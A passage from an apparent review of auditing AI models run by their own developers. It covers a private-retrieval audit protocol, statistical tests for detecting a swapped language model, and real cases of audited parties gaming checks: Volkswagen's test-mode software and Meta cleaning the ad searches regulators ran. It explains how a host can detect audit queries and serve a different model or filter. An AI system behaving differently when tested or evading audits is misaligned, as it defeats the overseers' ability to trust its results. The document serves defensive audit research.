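Godinot and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy, prompted by the case in which Meta could see what regulators were searching for. Their protocol, R2esPIR, lets the host see a large pool of possible questions but not which ones count toward the audit.

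It relies on private information retrieval, a way of fetching one entry from a database without revealing which one. Suppose the host's table holds four labels, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 separately and sends them to the host. The host multiplies each label by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results. The encryption allows this arithmetic without revealing the numbers, so the host gets an encrypted 1 that it cannot read and returns it to the auditor to decrypt. The host would do the same work for any other entry, so it learns nothing about which one the auditor chose.

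An audit then runs as follows:

1. The auditor and the host agree on a candidate set, a large collection of cases that should represent the people the system deals with. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for changes.
2. The host runs its model on every case and stores the labels in a table.
3. The host sends the auditor a digest of the table. This is a commitment: it doesn't reveal the labels, but the host can no longer change them unnoticed.
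4. The auditor draws its audit set at random from the candidates, adds a few canaries, and retrieves those labels privately.
5. The auditor checks a proof that the replies came from the committed table. It then calculates the parity gap and compares the canaries with their known answers.

A retrieval query took about a millisecond on a table of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes-or-no labels at one bit each, and 3.6 seconds on a table of 8 gibibytes. The auditor sees no more labels than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which matters to a company that wants to keep its model secret.

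A cheating host now has to doctor the table as a whole. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample may look less fair than the table it came from. The paper's main theorem says that a host can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by flipping

m = (|d_C| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

labels, rounded up, where d_C is the gap on the candidate set and N_min is the size of its smaller group. Take the earlier audit of 400 queries, drawn now from 2,000 candidates, with equal groups and a host that is 0.01 over the tolerance. To be 95 per cent sure of passing, the host would flip 220 labels by this formula, compared with two in the ordinary audit.

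That comparison overstates the protection the protocol gives. The theorem gives a number of flips that is enough to pass, but a host may manage with fewer. A host that accepted roughly even odds of passing could ignore the margin and flip ten labels. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, and the chance of canaries catching the flips depends on the proportion, so the auditor would be no more likely to catch the host. The extra protection therefore depends on the host wanting to be sure of passing. Such a host has to get its gap below the tolerance by the full margin, which is about 0.21 in this example. If the tolerance is smaller than the margin, the most the host can do is remove the gap from the table entirely.

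This happens throughout the paper's experiments. They use real datasets and trained models, but the manipulation figures are calculated from the formulas, and no attacker tried to beat the protocol. In these calculations, the host wants to hide half of its gap, the audit set is half of the candidate set, and the host recognises a canary one time in five. The table shows three of the seven settings, with 50 canaries in each.

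| Data and groups compared | True gap | Flips, ordinary audit | Flips, R2esPIR | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, R2esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (predicting reoffending), by race | 0.164 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 0.028 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (hate speech on Twitter), by language | 0.008 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

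In all seven settings the margin is larger than the tolerance, and the number of flips listed for R2esPIR is roughly the number needed to remove the whole gap. Removing all of the gap instead of half doubles the proportion of altered labels, so detection roughly doubles where it starts low. The protocol helps little on HateDay, where the gap is tiny and the smaller group is only 8 per cent of the candidates.

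The most serious limit for a self-hosted audit is that the protocol does not show which model produced the labels. A host could label all the candidates with a related, better-behaved model instead of its deployed one, commit to those labels and then follow every later step honestly. The digest would match and the proof would be valid. Only canaries that the auditor has labelled through the public service connect the table to the deployed model, and they work only if the host did not recognise the auditor there either. The chance of detecting the swap depends on how often the two models disagree. If they differ on 10 per cent of cases, 20 unrecognised canaries will reveal it about 88 per cent of the time, but if they differ on 0.5 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

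The paper also allows crowd workers to label the canaries. Those labels show whether an answer is correct, not whether the deployed model would have given it. A more accurate substitute would do better on such canaries than the deployed model, and an honest host would fail some through ordinary errors. The detection formula does not account for these false alarms. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to establishing whether the deployed model produced the answers. It uses cryptography to check a small share of a language model's requests, an approach related to the zero-knowledge proofs discussed later.

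### From classifiers to language models

The single-source result applies to language models almost unchanged, since its proof needs only a set of acceptable answers and a host that can supply them. The capacity result is less certain to apply because the 2024 experiments included no language models. That uncertainty may not matter much in practice, since according to the 2026 paper a host can override chosen outputs without retraining the model. The host could therefore use a filter to fit the audit even if the model itself were too rigid to do so.

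The arithmetic for flipped answers applies to any audit that counts answers. In the previous section's invented probe, the deployed checkpoint gave 120 harmful answers to 1,000 requests. If the pass mark were at most 50 harmful answers, the host would have to change 70 of them, and an auditor who placed 20 canaries at random would catch it about 77 per cent of the time. The auditor can do better by using as canaries requests that have already drawn a harmful answer through an ordinary account. If the host picks the 70 answers at random from the 120, the auditor would catch it about 99 per cent of the time with only five such canaries.

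R2esPIR would suit some language-model audits poorly because the host sees every candidate request. As with the invented probe, a developer could adjust its filter to block exactly those requests and then label the table truthfully. A larger and more varied pool of candidates would make this harder. Canaries would reveal the change only if the auditor had labelled them beforehand.

Canaries also depend on the model giving the same answer each time it is asked the same question. A classifier normally does this, but a language model may refuse a request one day and answer it the next, even if nobody has changed the model. One mismatch therefore proves very little, and the auditor has to compare distributions of answers, as the statistical tests for swapped language models do.

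## Experiments on detecting a substituted model

Researchers have measured how many requests a customer needs to detect that a reseller has substituted a cheaper language model, and how often the test would wrongly flag an honest seller. Some recent tests work well and cost only a few cents. But nearly all of them compare the seller's answers with answers from the genuine model, which an auditor of a proprietary model can get only from its developer.

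### The common design

The auditor sends the same prompts to two endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a particular model), one under suspicion and one trusted as the reference. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution, and the auditor rejects it if they differ by more than chance would explain. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest endpoint, and its power is how often it flags a dishonest one. A test can reach almost any power with enough false alarms or requests, so readers need to consider its power together with its false-alarm rate and the number of requests.

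Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Their version scores how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token, a word or piece of a word. Then

MMD = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the suspect set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

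If the same model wrote both sets, the result is close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets and recompute the result many times to learn how large it gets by chance.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The models were either watermarked, which biases their choice of words so that the text can be recognised later, or quantised, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. Power was much lower against the mildest quantisation, to 16 bits. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75 per cent.

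Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies in summer 2024. All offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could generate the reference answers themselves. They flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.) A flag shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference, but not why. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter a model's answers.

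Dilution, where the provider replaces only a fraction ε of the answers, is much harder to detect with this statistic. The average features of the mixed answers move only a fraction ε of the way towards the substitute's. Because MMD is a squared distance, it falls to ε² times its value under full replacement, or one per cent of that value when one answer in ten is replaced.

### Providers that try to pass

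*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested the main detection methods against providers that try to evade them. A provider might serve a quantised model, mix in a substitute at random, send recognised benchmark questions to the genuine model, or disclose as little as possible about each answer. The methods included classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing, questions about the model's identity, benchmark scores, MMD, and comparisons of log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to generate each token.

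The paper calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Tests on output text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Log probabilities carry more information, but in a production system they vary between runs even when the model is unchanged, and this noise hides the difference the auditor is looking for. The paper recommends secure hardware instead.

Later experiments measured several of these weaknesses. Asking a model its name is nearly useless. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64 per cent of fresh conversations, and that a suitable system prompt (the standing instructions a provider puts before the user's text) made every substitute identify itself as the advertised model. Classifiers work better, but they are less effective when the provider switches models partway through a conversation. When DeepSeek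 replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet after four turns, detection fell from 97 to 72 per cent because the substitute had picked up the style of the earlier replies.

Evading a benchmark also looks easy. Tian trained a simple classifier on several kinds of test question, and it recognised 98 per cent of them, except for questions about obscure facts, while mistaking only 1 per cent of real user requests for tests. It missed all the obscure-fact questions until it was given an example, and then caught 40 per cent.

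Limited disclosure can hide a substitution just as effectively. *API-TAIL* normally uses the claimed model's full vocabulary to measure how surprising each token is. With only the 20 most likely tokens, which is as much as many services reveal, its power on long answers fell from 69 to 8 per cent. The test detects a substitute mostly through tokens that the claimed model would hardly ever choose, and these fall outside the top 20.

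### Catching a small fraction

The 2026 methods handle dilution better because they look for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give. IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has its own habits. If the substitute gives a telltale answer with probability q, and the genuine model almost never does, the chance of catching it in m requests is

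1 − (1 − εq)^m.

This has the same form as the formula for canaries. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.5, 59 requests give a 95 per cent chance of detection, and halving ε roughly doubles the number needed. If the two models' answers overlap so much that no single answer reveals the substitution, halving ε quadruples the number of requests needed.

The researchers tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. They mixed real answers from different models to imitate a reseller that replaced 30 per cent of one model's answers with another's. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average and raised false alarms in 1.7 per cent of cases without substitution. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, which a calibration step had marked as too hard to tell apart. Many of the 54 pairs were closely related models.

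*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs that model over each returned answer and calculates

z = (surprise of the answer − surprise expected from the claimed model) / standard deviation.

An honest provider may run the model at a higher temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random. This raises the scores of the whole batch. The method therefore fits one temperature to the batch so that honest scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Across 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent.

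The test's power depended heavily on how closely the substitute was related to the claimed model. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with 200 requests and one answer in ten replaced.

| Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, served by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, served by its own developer | 42% | 0% |
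| Sibling with a different internal design | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |

A developer that hosts its own audit would most likely substitute a closely related model, such as a more cautious version of the same checkpoint. In the invented probe, the developer had to change only 7 per cent of the answers. Replacing the model entirely with a related one is easier to detect. Gao and colleagues' test had a better than even chance of detecting a Llama model that had been given one short round of further training.

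*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper test for full replacement. The auditor sends the suspect endpoint five simple questions, such as picking a number or a colour from a list, 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the answer frequencies with 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model. The auditor then combines the five results so that one large discrepancy counts heavily, which helps if the reseller has recognised some but not all of the questions. The researchers tried all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models. For the four models they examined at different budgets, the full test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit.

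### Honest endpoints that fail

Honest providers of the same model differ in hardware and rounding, and they may also set a different temperature, penalise repetition or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open-weight model. Its designers attribute this to real differences in rounding and software. If they are right, the test correctly detected differences between endpoints, but an auditor who treated each flag as a substituted model would have made 14 wrong accusations.

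The usual remedy is to widen the null hypothesis, so that an endpoint passes if its answers fit any of a range of legitimate configurations. *API-TAIL* calibrates its threshold on 16 to 19 such configurations. When the calibration left out the settings that penalise repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27 per cent of the time on short answers. Even with the full range, 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) gives such prompts as a reason to test which software tools a model calls instead of the text it writes.

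A wider null hypothesis also makes cheating harder to detect. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power against 10 per cent dilution once it had to tolerate the same range of configurations. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2026), which compares each answer with a batch from a local copy of the model, also had no power under these conditions. In a self-hosted audit, the developer would normally specify which configurations are legitimate, and a dishonest developer could list so many that its substitute fits one of them.

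Long conversations also cause false alarms. Tian collected reference answers in fresh conversations and compared them with the same model's answers late in a long one. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a substitution at least 55 per cent of the time for each of the nine models tried. When asked for a random digit, one Google model gave 3 in 94 per cent of fresh conversations but 7 in 77 per cent of long ones.

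Tian's own test, LINEUP, avoids this by sending the whole conversation so far to the developer's official endpoint several times and ranking the reseller's reply among the official ones. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any rank. On two closed models, the false-alarm rate was 5.6 per cent, and the test caught 81 per cent of substituted conversations after four turns. Those turns are part of an ordinary conversation, so the reseller has no test question to recognise.

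### Tests that need the provider's help

A provider that agrees to cooperate can build evidence of a model's identity into its service. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a watermark in the short reasoning summary that a model may show beside its answer. Before deployment, the auditor gives each model a secret set of tokens, about 30 per cent of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour them in its summaries. Later the auditor counts those tokens in a published summary. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the method caught an average of 97.5 to 100 per cent of substitutions, depending on the subject. Rewriting the summaries reduced average detection to 79 per cent on mathematics problems. The best forgery, made by training a substitute to imitate watermarked summaries, passed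 as genuine 63 per cent of the time against the weakest pair of models.

The watermark authenticates only the summary, so a provider could have the genuine model write the summary and another model write the answer, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The auditor also needs trusted access to the genuine model during setup, because a developer that supplied the wrong model then would get a valid watermark for that model.

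Much less work exists on checking activations or logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, when a remote host supplies them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes SVIP, a method in which the provider returns some of the model's internal states and the customer checks them using specially designed tasks. SVIP was built for open-source models and addresses only providers that substitute a cheaper model to save money. An auditor could also repeat the computation and compare the numbers, but *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that this requires a genuine copy of the model or checkers who hold one, and a closed provider offers neither. An auditor who receives activations from a developer's server therefore has no well-tested way to establish which model produced them.

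### Who supplies the reference

The tests use four kinds of reference, and the developer controls most of them if it is also the party under audit.

| Reference | Tests that use it | Position when a proprietary developer is audited |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the auditor's own computer | Gao and colleagues, *API-TAIL*, Zhu et al. | The developer does not release them |
| An endpoint trusted to serve the genuine model | IRIS, Miao and colleagues, LINEUP | The developer runs it |
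| A model enrolled before deployment | Zhang and colleagues | The developer supplies it, though the auditor holds the key |
| The same endpoint at an earlier date | Gao and colleagues | The developer ran it then too |

A customer who suspects a reseller can compare its answers with genuine ones from the developer, which has no reason to help the reseller cheat. A developer under suspicion supplies both sides of the comparison. If it loads the cautious sibling on both the audit endpoint and the "reference" endpoint, every test in the table will find a match. An earlier sample from the same endpoint can show that something has changed since, which helps with currency, but not whether the first model was the right one.

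### Sampling the public service

The auditor can still compare the audit endpoint with the public service. The developer runs both, but it can't easily manipulate the public service's responses unless it knows which requests come from the auditor. This comparison is also more useful, because the auditor mainly needs to know whether the audited model behaves like the one customers use.

Suppose the host in the invented probe runs the sibling and labels it the deployed checkpoint. The auditor then sees 20 harmful answers in 1,000. The auditor can check for the substitution without weights or a fingerprint by opening an ordinary business account, of the kind that gets the deployed checkpoint without the filter, and sending a random 100 of the same requests. If the public model had the audited rate of 2 per cent, it would give six or more harmful answers only about 1.5 per cent of the time. At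 the deployed checkpoint's true rate of 12 per cent, it would do so about 98.5 per cent of the time.

A consumer account would be far less useful. The filter lowers the deployed checkpoint's rate to 3 per cent, and telling that from the sibling's 2 per cent by counting would take roughly 5,000 requests to each model for 90 per cent power at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The auditor therefore has to match the configuration as well as the model. Repeated requests for help breaking into computers may also get the account suspended.

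The comparison should use the audit's own questions. A host can easily tell a request for a random digit from a request for attack code, so it could send the first to the deployed checkpoint and the second to the sibling. The host would then pass a separate identity test, but the safety results would come from the wrong model.

If the host also recognises the auditor's public account, statistical tests cannot detect the substitution, as the single-source proof implies. The host can serve the sibling to that account too, and the deployed checkpoint to everyone else. Both of the auditor's samples then come from the same model, so the null hypothesis is true and the test will flag the host no more often than it flags an honest one.

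*Trust from afar* reaches the same conclusion after experiments on GPT-2, in which an auditor with a trusted copy sends challenges to a remote model. The choice of challenge mattered more than the kind of modification. One responder switched models to defeat challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A model with a hidden trigger passed every ordinary set of challenges, but one query designed to look for triggers detected it. These results are encouraging for an auditor who can guess what the host is doing, but no statistical test can rule out audit-time switching, so the paper adds a cryptographic proof that ties each answer to a committed model.

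Short of that, the auditor can make the public sample harder to recognise. The best time to collect it is before submitting any code, when the host has not yet seen the questions. The developer could still attribute a mismatch to a model update made between the sample and the audit. The auditor should therefore sample the public service again after the audit, preferably through different accounts and with some questions the host has never received.

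## Cases from official statistics, industry and online platforms

In the experiments on swapped models, researchers mostly simulated a dishonest provider. Real examples come from older kinds of scrutiny, in which a government, a carmaker or an online platform supplied the evidence that outsiders used to judge it. Some of these hosts tried to mislead, one made a serious mistake, and in one case the two sides still disagree about how much went wrong.

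### Greece's deficit

A statistical agency is a neutral custodian only while nobody in charge of it cares what the results are. In 2009 Greece's statistical service was part of the finance ministry and calculated the government's deficit. EU governments report their deficit and debt twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and EU rules cap the deficit at 3 per cent of GDP. Eurostat saw the totals and some supporting tables. It could visit and ask about methods, but it had little power to inspect the underlying accounts.

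In October 2009 Greece's newly elected government raised the forecast for that year's deficit from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent of GDP, according to EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010). On 21 October Eurostat announced that it could not vouch for the Greek figures. The European Commission then published its *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), which EUobserver quotes as finding "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009". According to a summary in European Sources Online's *Greece condemned for falsifying data*, the Commission also found that political pressure had obstructed the collection of accurate statistics, and warned that the true deficit might be even higher. Eurostat's reservation about the figures was still in force in February 2010, as an opinion by the Council of the European Union (2010) shows.

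The estimate of Greece's 2009 deficit rose to 13.6 per cent in April 2010. An EU official told MNI (2010), a financial news agency, that swaps arranged by Goldman Sachs to conceal government debt were "not in the numbers yet". A European Parliament summary records that Eurostat staff then went to Greece to examine the methods, and that the Greek authorities sent in new figures on 10 November. These put the deficit at 15.4 per cent.

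Concealment accounted for only part of that increase. The 3.7 per cent figure was a forecast made before the year ended, and the official who spoke to MNI said both sides had understood it to be uncertain. The Council of the European Union also lists real overspending, including a public wage bill 0.7 per cent of GDP above target. The European Commission's *Annex 1* (2010) acknowledges that some revision between spring and autumn is normal in most member states. An outsider who saw only the totals could not have separated the bad luck from the misreporting, which is why Eurostat wanted to see the accounts.

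Eurostat had wanted audit powers for some time. Member states rejected a proposal for them in 2005, after an earlier round of revisions to Greek figures, but agreed to one in July 2010. When Eurostat finds significant risks or problems with a country's figures, it can now examine the accounts of government bodies at every level, from ministries to municipalities, and the bookkeeping behind them. A further regulation in 2011 allowed fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for a country that misrepresents its deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence.

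The new powers did less to protect the official who had to report the figures. Andreas Georgiou took over the Greek statistical office in 2010 and produced the figures that Eurostat accepted. Prosecutors in Greece then accused him of inflating the deficit. The courts eventually dropped that charge, but in 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for sending figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that he had not had a fair trial.

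### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel engines contained software that detected emissions tests, so the company did not have to falsify any readings. Regulators run these tests in a laboratory, with the car's driven wheels on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the car ran its emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

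The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, found the discrepancy while hoping to show that diesel cars sold in the United States were cleaner than those in Europe. It commissioned West Virginia University, whose engineers put portable equipment in the back of two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California. They reported in 2014 that the Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat's 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when the California regulator tested the same cars on rollers.

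Despite that strong evidence, the matter took more than a year to settle. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions explained the results, and at the end of 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. The California regulator tested the updated cars, which still exceeded the limit. It and the federal agency then refused to approve the next year's diesel models until the company could explain why. The engineers had shown that road and laboratory results differed, but they could not show why. Volkswagen admitted to the software behind the difference only in September 2015, when the regulators were withholding an approval it needed.

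In AI audit terms, this is audit-time switching within a single product. A regulator who compared a hash of the engine software in the test car with one from a customer's car would have found a match and missed the cheat, because every car carried both modes. The software could detect the test because the schedule was public and laboratory conditions were easy to recognise. The engineers got round this by measuring a car in ordinary use, much as an auditor of an AI model might send requests through an ordinary customer account.

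### Searches that came back clean

A host can also learn the test from the people running it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a public Ad Library where anyone can search the ads on its platforms. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, many with faked celebrity endorsements. A Reuters investigation of December 2025, based on internal company documents and reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes what Meta did next.

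Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff understood that regulators treated searches of its ad library as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library most often typed to find fraudulent advertisements. Then they ran those searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. One memo reported fewer than 100 such advertisements in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. Staff wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

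Japan did not impose the rule, although Reuters does not establish that the clean searches were the reason. Meta added the method to what its staff called a global playbook and compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for. It also changed the library to show only active advertisements by default, which left out those Meta had already blocked, and made each search trigger a new check of the results.

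Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about removing scam advertisements. He said the company took them off its platforms altogether, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platform. Every deletion did remove a real scam, which the regulators would presumably have wanted gone. But fewer scams in the regulators' searches would indicate fewer on the platform only if those searches were a fair sample of all the advertising, and they stopped being one when Meta's staff cleaned up those searches in particular. An AI developer would be doing the same thing if it adjusted a safety filter to block exactly the 1,000 requests in an auditor's code. The regulators' searches gave accurate results, but those results were little guide to the advertisements that other search terms would have found.

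The platforms as a whole looked very different. Another document that Reuters saw, dated December 2024, estimated that Meta's users worldwide were shown 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day. That figure is global, so it cannot be compared directly with the Japanese searches. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the European Commission announced a preliminary finding on 3 December 2026 that Meta had broken EU law in its handling of scam advertisements, and said that it had found millions of them. The finding does not concern the library searches, and Meta firmly rejected it.

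A regulator could have weakened the tactic by changing the search terms each time, or by drawing advertisements at random from ordinary users' feeds. Those checks would have shown only that the results differed. Reuters learned from Meta's internal documents how and why the company cleaned the searches.

### Half the users missing

Facebook's data for Social Science One went wrong without any apparent intention to deceive. Two American professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, set up the project in 2018 so that academics could study the platform's effect on democracy. Facebook compiled a table of web links that people had shared, with counts of how many users had seen or clicked on each. It added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Researchers worked with these counts and never saw the records behind them.

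In September 2021 The Washington Post and The New York Times reported that the American figures covered only about half of Facebook's American users. Facebook had left out everyone whose political leanings its systems could not detect. This omission mattered for research on politics because people who seldom engage with political pages probably read and share different things from people who often do. Facebook called the omission a technical error and apologised to the researchers. Godinot and colleagues count the episode among cases where errors in shared data undermined published academic work.

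Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, in Italy, had noticed the problem when he found that the data did not match a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August. The report was hardly an independent source, since Facebook had produced both, but the figures were calculated separately and nobody had reconciled them. A company that meant to deceive could have checked that they matched before publishing.

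The error had lasted through many analyses because the counts were real and consistent with one another, and a researcher who repeated a colleague's analysis would have got the same answer from the same incomplete table. The added noise also meant that nobody could expect the figures to match another source exactly. Running the code faithfully and repeating the analysis do not help if the host has left half the population out of the file before anyone's code arrives.

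### Independence by permission

Meta's studies of the 2020 US election came closest to the arrangement proposed for code-to-data audits. University researchers designed experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part, and Meta's employees handled the data. As safeguards, the company, then called Facebook, promised that the team would register its plans and hypotheses before the studies, publish the results in open-access journals, and release de-identified data so that others could check the work (Facebook, 2020). It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the process and comment on it publicly.

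Wagner spent three years observing Meta's research partnership with outside academics on the 2020 US election. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with him after the first four papers appeared, reports that his work involved 350 online meetings, more than 500 hours of observation and 41 interviews with people on the project. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it, so they could not see the raw data, which was open only to people on Meta's payroll. They checked code and could watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis. They also had the final say on research design, interpretation and the framing of each paper.

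Meta kept the right to refuse anything that might endanger users' privacy or break a legal obligation, and it ruled out experiments that would have required new features. In a commentary in Science, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

Wagner's interview suggests how the need for permission can shape a study even when nobody falsifies anything. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One research team asked Meta for network data, which show who is connected to whom, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible and that another team on the project was using a different kind. Wagner could not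 tell whether the earlier refusal came from reticence or a misunderstanding.

He was equally careful about the order of publication. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told him they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first headlines suggested that Facebook had done little to polarise Americans. What he saw is consistent with Meta wanting such headlines, but also with a practical reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. The academics also agreed to the order.

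Several researchers and Wagner told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the outsiders had full operational and intellectual independence. These statements are compatible with the network-data episode, because researchers can request only data they know exists. An earlier section recommended asking developers precise questions in writing, but researchers can likewise ask only about what they know exists.

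The more serious dispute concerns one of the four papers, by Guess and colleagues. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order and compared it with the normal, algorithmically ranked feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed. A reader could reasonably conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

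However, Meta altered the normal feed for part of that period. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes during the experiment, some of them meant to push down unreliable news after the election. A congressional committee and The New York Times had described these "break-glass" measures, but the paper on the experiment did not report them. To estimate their effect, Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset covering views of more than a thousand news sources over about a year. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24 per cent after the election and stayed down until early March 2021.

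By a rough calculation, the criticism weakens the finding but does not overturn it. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, without them the share would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 per cent of the chronological feed's. The ranked feed would still have looked better, but by 22 per cent instead of 41. The true adjustment could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. It could also be larger, because a surge of false claims about the vote may have hidden some of the effect. The calculation also combines figures from two papers that define untrustworthy content differently, one by the record of whoever posted it and the other by ratings of news sites.

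Guess and colleagues had written that their results might have been different under another ranking system. This was a fair general warning, but readers could not tell from it that the system had changed midway. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time, and both the company and its research partners said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal passage in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of Science, thought no correction was warranted, but he published an editorial because he wanted people who came across the paper before the 2024 election to know about the concern.

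Nobody has shown that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and it had an obvious other reason to do so in November 2020. But an outsider could not have told which reason was behind the change. Companies do not register changes to their algorithms as researchers register their hypotheses, and the timing and exact effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. The critics had to rely on the Social Science One table of links, which had been missing half of its American users until 2021 and which Meta has not updated since 2022.

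Some researchers have since found a way to run experiments without the platform. *Platform-independent experiments on social media* (2025), a commentary in *Science*, discusses an experiment that changed how visible polarising content was in people's feeds and found that this can affect their feelings about the opposing party. This method avoids the host's control over the treatment, but it cannot replace the platform's internal records. Legal duties to share data have not yet filled that gap. In October 2025 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that neither TikTok nor Meta was giving researchers adequate access even to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

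### Study 329, reanalysed on the company's own system

An audit can succeed even when the audited company hosts it. In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran Study 329, which assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to the antidepressant paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 article by Keller and colleagues described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective. *Restoring Study 329*, a reanalysis by Le Noury and colleagues published in the BMJ in 2015, found that neither drug worked better than the placebo and that both caused more harm. On the main depression scale, patients on paroxetine had improved by 10.7 points and those on placebo by 9.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reanalysis also found more suicidal and self-harming behaviour among the paroxetine patients than the 2001 article had reported.

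Much of the evidence came through GSK. The company let the researchers read patient-level data on a remote desktop that it controlled. The data included the case report forms that doctors had filled in for each patient, about 77,000 pages in all, which the software showed one page at a time. After roughly 1,000 hours of work, the team had reviewed the forms of 93 patients, about a third of the patients. They had chosen those who had dropped out of the trial or become suicidal, because unreported harm was most likely among them.

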